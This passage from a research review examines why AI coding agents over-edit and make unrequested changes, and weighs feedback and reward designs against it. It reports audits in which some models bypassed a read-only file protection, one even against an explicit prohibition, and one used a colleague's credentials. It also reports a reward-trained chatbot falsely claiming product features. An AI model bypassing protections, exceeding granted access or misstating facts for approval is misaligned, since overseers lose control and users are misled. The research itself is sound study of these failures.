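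Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers to ignore whether a patch had proper tests. But an agent could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor would, which counted against it. The models are also more than a year old. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks in training. That would probably make their patches look more like the developers' own, and so easier to accept.

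The study suggests that a careful maintainer's acceptance is a stricter standard than a test suite. Contrary to the hypothesis, adding it to a test-based reward could therefore teach an agent to do less. A hurried user's acceptance might add little or make the problem worse.

### Training that rewards pressing on

Moonshot AI attributes the "excessive proactiveness" of its model Kimi K3 to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. The model's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists this trait among the model's limitations. When Kimi K3 meets a small problem or an unclear request, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf.

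Moonshot doesn't explain how that would happen, but the incentive is easy to infer. A simulated project usually has nobody to answer questions, so an agent that stops to ask gets no reward, while one that guesses gets the reward with some probability p. If a wrong guess scores no lower than stopping, guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero. Cursor's Composer had the opposite incentive and learned to ask too often. If this explanation is right, overreach should be most common when a request is ambiguous or something blocks the work, whether or not users notice the result.

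Lim and Neo found some support for this in their audits. Kimi K3 was the most likely of the three models to respond to plain questions by making edits. In another test, the agent needed to change a file but got an error saying it was read-only. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting round the protection entirely when the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited it, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did. This suggests that Moonshot's advice to write explicit limits into the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) or a similar project file may not always work.

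The other results fit Moonshot's explanation less well. Without the prohibition, GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the protection most often, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials. If training on long tasks produced a general tendency to keep going, the same model would probably lead in all three tests, unless the other developers trained for long tasks differently. Moonshot published no comparison between versions of Kimi K3 trained with more and fewer long tasks, so its explanation remains a guess, though one informed by its knowledge of the training.

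### Rewriting code in the model's own style

An agent may also change code because it would have written it differently. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having five models write their own working versions of functions from real Rust projects, based on a description. If a draft failed, one copy of the model compared it with the original and described a fix, and another copy wrote the fix without seeing the original. The researchers discarded any version that overlapped with the original by more than half. Each model then made the same requested change to its own version and to the other models' versions. In one case, a model renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated edit.

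The researchers stripped out comments and formatting, counted the characters each model changed, and scaled the counts for each task so that 0 was the smallest edit by any of the five models and 1 was the largest. The four open-weight models edited their own code less than another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons. Qwen3.5 had the largest gap, averaging 0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on code by Olmo 3 7B. Seven of the 16 differences were statistically significant. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern and made its smallest edits to another model's code.

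The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because each model's set includes only functions it was able to write. Olmo 3 7B's set has 68 functions and Qwen3.5's has 549, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty. Still, the direction is fairly consistent, and it implies that a model with strong habits should rename and restructure code more than it adds features, and should do so less when it continues its own earlier code. This explanation doesn't establish where a model's style came from. If users' decisions helped shape that style, acceptance would still be part of the cause.

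Zhong and colleagues told Olmo 3 7B to leave names, control flow and error handling alone, but this had little effect. Its edits shrank slightly on code from three of the five models and grew on code from the other two. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, larger models responded much better to requests for minimal repairs, so this weakness may be particular to small models.

Training worked better. The researchers multiplied a reward for building and passing tests by a second reward,

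1 / (1 + 0.33 × D/D₀),

where D measures the size of the model's edit and D₀ the size of the original developer's. An edit as large as the developer's scores 0.75, and one ten times as large scores 0.23. After training, Olmo 3 7B's edits were less than half as large on code from most of the models, and a larger share of them passed every test, except on the model's own code. There was a cost, because the model returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged and sometimes failed to carry a requested renaming through.

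This is some of the best evidence that a reward can reduce over-editing, but it doesn't establish what caused the over-editing. Zhong and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with a version trained on tests alone, so practice on the task may have helped the penalty make the edits smaller. The model they trained, Olmo 3 7B, made the largest edits of the five before this training. Its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, is a research nonprofit with no code editor from which to collect acceptances, so users pressing Keep are unlikely to have taught the model to rewrite their code.

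### Requests and reviewers that invite more

Some overreach comes from how people set up the work after training. A user who writes "Clean this up" leaves the agent to decide what counts as clean. In tests by Qu and colleagues, agents overstepped less when the prompt stated the scope, and the same model behaved very differently in different agent software.

Review can also lead an agent to do unrequested work. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one agent writes a patch, a second reviews it and a third criticises the review. One task asked for a new option in the part of the astronomy library Astropy that writes tables. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. In the three-agent version, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user separately called the matching function for reading tables. The critic did not reject the question, and the first agent responded by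 adding a new function and removing an existing setting. The 32-line patch failed the tests.

Qiu and Gill describe this as scope creep. The reviewer's question made sense, since people who write a table often want to read it back, and the patch may have failed because the agent handled that case badly. But the question turned a possible concern into work the user hadn't requested. No reward changed between the two runs, so training can't explain the difference between them.

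In another case, review shortened the patch. The plotting library Matplotlib was losing some settings when a user cleared a chart. Working alone, the agent wrote 45 lines to restore the settings afterwards. With review, it wrote about 20 lines that stopped the program from discarding them, and only this shorter patch passed. Over all 500 tasks, the reviewed version solved 75.2% and the single agent 71.6%. Qiu and Gill did not count how often review enlarged a patch, so these two cases show only that review can lengthen or shorten a patch, not which is more common.

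### How far users' decisions reach the models

The case that user acceptance causes unrequested work is strongest where a company is known to use acceptance as a reward. Few companies are known to do this. Cursor has done so for Tab and Composer, and OpenAI did so for the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

Many more companies have permission to use people's data than describe how they use it. GitHub's policy covers accepted suggestions, but users' decisions only indirectly affect the reward for Copilot's newest completion model. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. A company with that permission might only draw realistic tasks from the sessions, without rewarding a model for what users kept.

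The company that trains a model may not see whether users accept its changes. When someone uses an OpenAI model in another company's editor, the editor records whether the user kept the change, and OpenAI can't train on that record unless the editor's maker shares it. Overreach in a model that many people use through other companies' products is therefore weaker evidence that training on user acceptance causes overreach than the same behavior in Composer, where one company ran the editor and trained the agent.

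### An experiment that would separate the causes

A developer could separate these causes by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the same tests and graders, and adding the acceptance reward for only one. Both copies would then work on the same new requests in the same agent software, and reviewers who didn't know which copy had done the work would label each addition as requested or unrequested. If unrequested additions were equally common in both, the acceptance reward would not be the cause, even if users often kept them.

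The test would need a manageable number of requests. If 20% of patches contain an unrequested addition without the acceptance reward and 23% contain one with it, about 1,500 patches from each version would make that difference twice its standard error. Training would take more resources. Two runs can differ by chance even with identical rewards, so a convincing result would need several runs of each kind.

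Sorting the additions by how easily users notice them would also help. An acceptance reward favours additions that users overlook, since users delete the conspicuous ones and leave the others. Checklists, tests and long tasks don't have this effect, so an increase concentrated in additions that are hard to notice, such as redundant error handling, would be hard to explain by those causes. An equal increase in additions of every kind would suggest that the reward simply favoured doing more.

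Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest to this design, since Han and colleagues varied only the weight on predicted approval. They measured hearts, length and goodbyes, but not how much of each answer the user had requested. Ryu and colleagues varied the reward and measured needless content, but their study involved no user decisions. None of the studies of coding agents described so far combines user decisions with a measure of needless content.

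## Feedback designs that separate wanted from merely kept

Developers can make their training signal more informative without first establishing why their models add things. A kept edit is ambiguous because the user decided early, accepted or rejected all the changes together, and could keep them by doing nothing. Developers can change each of these conditions. They can also penalize additions directly, without asking users.

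### Learning from what users change

A user's edits to a draft show what was wrong with it, which a plain rejection does not. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) designed a writing assistant that learns from such edits without retraining the underlying model. The assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. They score each round by the smallest number of tokens the user would have had to insert, delete or replace, where lower is better. A language model then describes a preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points". When a similar document comes up, the assistant retrieves the relevant descriptions and adds them to its instructions. Users can read and correct the descriptions.

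In tests with 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails, this method required less editing than the alternatives. But the user was simulated by GPT-4, which checked whether each draft matched a preset preference and rewrote it if it didn't. Such a user never keeps an unnecessary paragraph just to avoid the effort of deleting it, so the experiment's design excluded passive keeping.

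With real users, the method would still treat unedited text as approved. If the edits fall below a set threshold, the assistant stores the preference it just used as correct for that kind of document. For example, if it wrongly guesses that someone likes formal closings in emails to friends, and that person sends one such email without deleting the closing, the assistant treats its guess as confirmed.

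In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) retrained the completion model of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant used at Tencent, using the text that programmers finally left in place. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the user moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, the system records the text that is now between the two parts. Another language model shortens this text to something a user could check in seconds, and the completion model is trained to produce the shortened version. If the user deleted a comment before moving on, the comment is not in the training example.

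Over five months of improvements to this process, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of users' code that came from the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Users outside the company also accepted more. These results suggest that the model's output became more useful, but they don't show whether it included fewer unwanted additions, because acceptance is the measure in doubt. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final text may be a developer's temporary "compromise". Recording also stops when the user leaves that part of the code, so a clean-up the following week isn't recorded.

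Unlike training on accepted outputs, training on final texts can still reduce unwanted additions. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs contain a needless helper function, and users delete one in five of them before moving on. A model that imitates the final texts would include the helper in 24% of its outputs. After five rounds, the share would be about 10%, assuming users never write such helpers themselves. If users deleted none of the helpers, the share would stay at 30%.

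The same process can also reduce additions that most people want. If one user in ten deleted added tests, the share of outputs with tests would fall from 30% to about 18% over five rounds. Dong and colleagues met a related problem when they trained the model on cases where it should suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one such case for every ten others worked best. With too many, the model made suggestions too rarely.

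### Asking after the consequences are known

Users usually judge an addition before they have experienced its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the judgment comes later. In their main example, a chatbot advises a shopper, the shopper decides whether to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next. An evaluator then rates the advice. The chatbot can't earn a better rating by exaggerating the product's merits, because exaggeration doesn't improve the simulated product.

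Language models played both the shoppers and the evaluators during training. Afterwards, 200 people recruited online each used one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. They rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

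| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product, with lower positive scores for more expensive suitable ones. The ratings users gave before the outcome hardly differed between the two chatbots, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution.

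For a coding agent, a company could ask users a month later whether a helper function had been useful, or simulate further work on the project and show an evaluator how it went. Such a simulation might include follow-up tasks like those Patel and colleagues gave their agents. But unrequested code is harder to judge than a television in the shopping study, where the outcome showed whether the product had a feature the user had asked for. No comparable fact shows whether an abstraction is worth maintaining. Delayed feedback on the whole change would also still combine judgments of the helper function and the fix. Liang and colleagues expect long, multi-stage processes to need more elaborate simulations.

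Users can also undervalue precautions in hindsight. Suppose an unrequested error check takes 2 minutes to read and has a 5% chance of preventing a failure that would waste an hour. It saves a net 1 minute on average, but 95% of users will have only lost 2 minutes by the time the company asks them about it. If asked whether the check turned out to be useful, most will say no, and training on their answers would teach the agent to leave it out. Asking how much time the check saved or wasted would give the right average, but only with enough answers to include some of the rare cases where it prevented a failure.

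### What silence means when deleting takes effort

Many users won't answer when a company asks for feedback, so the company still has to interpret their silence. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a fixed rule: a language model reads the user's next message and counts moving on to the next stage as positive feedback. The rule is simple, but it assumes that dissatisfied users will say so.

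*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports online studies in which people used rewards and punishments to teach a virtual agent, such as an animated dog that had to chase rats out of a field. In 125 of 227 training sessions, people usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. They usually did the reverse, punishing wrong moves and ignoring correct ones, in only 6, so silence meant disapproval much more often than approval. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both kinds of move, and in the other 3 they seldom responded at all.

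Their model describes each trainer with three numbers. The chance of staying silent is μ₊ after a move the trainer considers correct and μ₋ after one they consider wrong, and ε is the chance that they misjudge the move. The probability of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct move, and

εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong one.

If trainers misjudge fewer than half of the moves, their silence is evidence that a move was correct only when they are more likely to stay silent after a move they judge correct (μ₊) than after one they judge wrong (μ₋). In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog, and compared an algorithm that inferred each trainer's habits with one that assumed trainers responded to most moves. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with the first algorithm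 and 23% with the second. Only 26 people in this comparison finished training at least one dog, and they came from dog-training forums, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is common practice.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's additions. Suppose half of them are wanted, and users keep 95% of the wanted ones. If they also keep 70% of the unwanted ones, a kept addition has a 58% chance of being wanted. If they keep only 10% of the unwanted ones, the chance is 90%. The log entry for a kept addition is the same in both cases. The dog could work out its trainer's habits because explicit rewards and punishments had shown it which moves were right in some situations. A company would similarly need a sample of additions for which it knows what users wanted.

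Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to explain why users leave so many unwanted additions alone. They treat any human reaction as a choice among options, in which better options are exponentially more likely. Switching off a robot is informative, for example, because the person could have done nothing. For an addition, the options are to keep it, which is worth v, or to delete it, which costs the effort c. Putting these values into their formula gives

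P(keep) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v + c))),

where β describes how reliably people choose the better option. The formula contains v and c only as a sum, so a developer who assumes that deleting is free will overestimate the value of the addition by exactly c.

In the earlier bug-fix example, the helper wasted 2 minutes and took 3 to remove. If β is 1 per minute, users keep it in 73% of cases. A developer who ignored the removal time would conclude that the helper saves 1 minute. If deleting it took no time, users would keep it in only 12% of cases.

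Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the available options can lead to wrong conclusions. Users who haven't noticed the helper can't choose to delete it. If only half of the users notice it, 87% will keep it, and the same developer would conclude that it saves nearly 2 minutes.

A company could measure how much the effort of removing the helper affects whether users keep it by giving a random group a button that deletes it with one click. If the helper wastes 2 minutes, cutting the removal time from 3 minutes to almost nothing would reduce the share of users who keep it from 73% to about 12%. If the helper saves 2 minutes, the share would fall only from 99% to 88%. A large drop would therefore suggest that users had been tolerating the helper, although the button might also draw their attention to it. Any correction for removal effort has to be roughly right, because a company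 that overestimates the effort will mistake welcome additions for tolerated ones and train its agent to do too little.

Expectations can distort explicit verdicts too. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how its performance compares with their expectations. Programmers used to padded code may therefore approve of an agent that still pads its code, but less than they expected.

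### Offering an addition separately

An agent can also deliver the fix alone and offer the helper as a separate change. The user then judges the two separately, and ignoring the helper counts against it. This is harder if the agent has built the fix around the helper, because it must first write a version of the fix that works without it.

The disadvantage is that an offer takes up the user's attention even when they decline it. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu et al., 2025), programmers worked more efficiently with an agent that volunteered help than with one that waited for prompts, but the volunteered help also disrupted their work.

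Timing strongly affects how often developers accept code suggestions. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* followed nine developers as an assistant changed when it made suggestions. They accepted 4.9% of suggestions when these came after every keystroke, 15.4% when the assistant waited for a fixed pause of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, and 18.6% when it adjusted the delay to their recent responses. In the first phase, 8.7% of rejections came within 0.3 seconds, which the researchers considered too fast for the developers to have read the suggestion. In the last phase, under 0.4% did.

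Because the three phases came one after another, some of the improvement may be due to practice, and the researchers didn't measure how much time the interruptions took. But the instant dismissals suggest that developers may reject a badly timed offer without considering it. The researchers also set longer delays during debugging, when developers are more sensitive to interruptions. An agent that fixes a bug and then immediately proposes a clean-up may be interrupting at a bad time.

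Whether an agent should offer an addition depends on how many people want it and how long the offer takes to consider. Suppose a helper would save 5 minutes for one user in five and waste 2 minutes for everyone else. Including it for everybody loses 0.6 minutes per user on average (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2). If reading the offer takes half a minute and only the users it helps accept, offering it saves 0.5 minutes per user on average. If reading takes a full minute, offering the helper is no better than leaving it out.

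Separate offers can lead to too many suggestions or too few. If a company rewards accepted offers without penalising declined ones, the agent may learn to end every task with a list of proposals. If many users ignore offers out of habit, the agent may learn to stop suggesting even things they would have liked. An agent that asks before every uncertain edit may also end up asking questions instead of doing the work, as Composer did when its editing collapsed.

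### Leaving the addition out at random

A company can leave an addition out of a random share of answers to see what users do without it. Suppose an agent normally adds tests to its bug fixes and users keep them in 90% of cases, but when it leaves the tests out, only 12% of users request them or write their own.

Let a be the effort of requesting or writing a test. Users keep a test if its value v is greater than −c, and they request or write one if v is greater than a. Anyone who requests or writes a test wants it, because v is then above zero, and anyone who wants a test will keep it, because any value above zero is above −c. So if all users notice the tests and know their value, the share who want them is between 12% and 90%. Random assignment is essential because it makes the two groups of users similar in their needs.

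The range is wide because 78% of users don't value the test enough to request it or dislike it enough to delete it. These users include people who would mildly welcome a test and people who would rather not have one. The range can be wide even when the two percentages are quite precise. With 1,000 users in each group, chance would typically shift each figure by only about one percentage point.

The company can narrow the range by making it easier to remove the tests in one version and to add them in the other. With a button for each, the share of users who keep the tests might fall to 70% and the share who request them might rise to 45%. Between 45% and 70% of users would then want the tests. Requiring a third group to choose, as in the organ-donation experiment, could give a single estimate, but those users would have to answer a question that the others don't.

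Inattention widens the range without making it wrong, because someone who never notices a test keeps it whether they want it or not, which can only raise the upper figure. But the range can be wrong if users have false beliefs about the tests. If they delete valuable tests because they think they are redundant, the share who would benefit could be above 90%. Users may also reject a good test because the fix that came with it didn't work, so the company would need to look separately at cases where users rejected everything.

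Neither end of the range is a safe target for training. Training an agent to add tests only as often as users request them would fail users who want tests but don't think to ask, while training it to add them as often as users keep them would leave its behavior unchanged. The average may also combine very different projects, such as shared libraries whose maintainers insist on tests and throwaway scripts that don't need any.

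Random withholding can provide evidence beyond users' choices, because the company can compare what happens later in the two groups. If projects with added tests have fewer bugs a month later, the tests were useful even to people who never looked at them. However, some users go without something valuable during the experiment. This may be acceptable for tests or comments, but it would be hard to justify for a check that prevents data loss.

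### Charging for unneeded changes

The most direct design reduces the reward for any change the task didn't need, as GitHub did for unnecessary comments. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, tested this idea on tasks where they knew in advance how small the repair could be. They took 400 Python problems with working solutions, averaging about ten lines, and planted one or two small errors in each, such as a reversed comparison or an off-by-one count. They used only programs that then failed their tests. Undoing the errors changes at most two lines, and in half of the problems it changes a single token.

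They measured over-editing as

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where C is the broken program, G is the known repair and M is the model's repair. The distance d is the number of tokens that differ, divided by the length of the longer program. If E is 0.2, the model changed roughly an extra fifth of the function.

In one problem that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and inserted 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Its version and the one-line repair passed the same five tests. To see whether E reflects what people care about, the researchers asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs. In about 95% of the cases with a clear majority, the developers found the repair with the lower E easier to review. Of 100 high-E repairs checked separately, 79 contained needless edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.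 A penalty based on E would therefore sometimes apply to a reasonable solution.

The simplest remedy Zhu and colleagues tested was adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. E fell in all 50 combinations of models and settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131. The complexity that models added to the code fell by 26.6%, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, E fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed. More reasoning and larger models didn't reliably help.

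About two-thirds of the excess remained even with the instruction. The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 530 working repairs with heavy over-editing (E of at least 0.5). About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again instead of correcting the existing code, and 24% added features such as plotting. Many repairs fell into several categories. Users are likely to keep the added checks and fallbacks.

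Zhu and colleagues then used four methods to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 4,141 broken programs to make smaller repairs. The table shows its results on kinds of errors that weren't in its training data. Before training, it scored 32.6% on a separate test of general coding ability.

| Training method | Repairs that passed | Excess, E | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the known repair | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
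| Copy the 3 smallest working repairs out of 8 attempts | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Learn to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a charge for excess | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that copied known repairs had passed 93.2% of tasks with familiar errors, so it had mostly learned to fix those particular errors. The low E in the first row covers only the repairs that still worked. Echo may have the same problem because its model also copies target texts, although its examples come from varied real work instead of a short list of artificial errors.

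In the reinforcement learning runs, a failed repair scored −0.2 and a working one scored 0.1 − E, so a working repair with E above 0.3 scored lower than a failure. The reward still didn't encourage the model to give up. An attempt with probability p of working had an expected reward p(0.3 − E) higher than that of a certain failure, and this difference is positive for any reasonably small repair. Under Composer's reward, the agent could avoid a penalty by not editing, but here leaving the bug in place scored −0.2.

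A further comparison, which Zhong and colleagues' experiment lacked, shows that the penalty itself made the difference. When the researchers rewarded the same model only for passing the tests, E was 0.189, compared with 0.050 with the penalty, and 73.5% of its repairs passed, compared with 78.2%. More penalties aren't always better, since adding a second one for complex code raised E to 0.151.

The trained model also made smaller changes when fixing real bugs in Java programs, changing 35 tokens on average instead of 52. It repaired only 7.0% of these bugs, compared with 7.4% before training, so this is weak evidence about how a capable agent would behave. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes a similar method, which improved a measure of precise repair by up to 34% while correctness stayed stable. The measure divides the number of changed lines by program length, so one extra line counts twenty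 times as much in a 5-line program as in a 100-line one.

Both methods were tested on small, self-contained repairs, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out new features and large redesigns. When a user requests a new feature, nobody knows the smallest sufficient change in advance. A developer would have to estimate it with a language-model judge or by pruning the patch, and pruning often removes code the task needs. The penalty also depends on an addition's size and not on whether the user wants it, so it penalizes a welcome test as much as a useless one of the same length.

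A company could still use a penalty to correct an acceptance reward. Users' decisions to keep an addition reflect v + c, so subtracting c, the effort of removing it, leaves an estimate of v. In the bug-fix example, the helper would score its apparent 1-minute benefit minus a 3-minute penalty, for a total of −2. This works only if users noticed the helper and the company has estimated c well.

### Choosing between the designs

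The designs differ most in whether they depend on users noticing an addition. Those that rely on users to delete or decline additions work best when the additions are easy to notice.

| Design | Main cost | What it can detect | How it could make a model too passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from edits | Low, if the product already records edits | Additions that at least some users delete | Additions that most users want disappear because a minority deletes them |
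| Hindsight feedback | Long waits or realistic simulations | Harm that appears after the session | Users see the cost of a precaution but rarely its benefit |
| Modelling silence | A sample in which users' wishes are known | How much a kept addition says about approval | The company overestimates removal costs |
| Separate offers | Users' time and attention | Additions that users want enough to accept | Users ignore offers of things they would have liked |
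| Random withholding | Some users go without useful additions | The range of users who want an addition, and its later effects | The company treats the share who ask as the share who want it |
| Direct charges | A known repair or a reliable judge | Changes beyond what the task needs | The charge outweighs the reward for difficult or useful work |

A company that already trains on kept edits could sensibly start by randomly withholding a few common additions, such as tests, comments and error checks. That would show which additions to penalize in training and which to offer separately, without an experiment on every kind of edit. Learning from users' edits could continue in the background, since it costs little and covers additions the experiments left out.

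Any of these designs also needs to measure how much requested work the agent leaves undone. Otherwise a fall in unrequested additions could look like progress when the agent has just become less willing to edit. Zhu and colleagues could tell the difference because a repair that left the bug in place failed its tests. For requests without tests, reviewers could check a sample of sessions for both missing work and needless additions.
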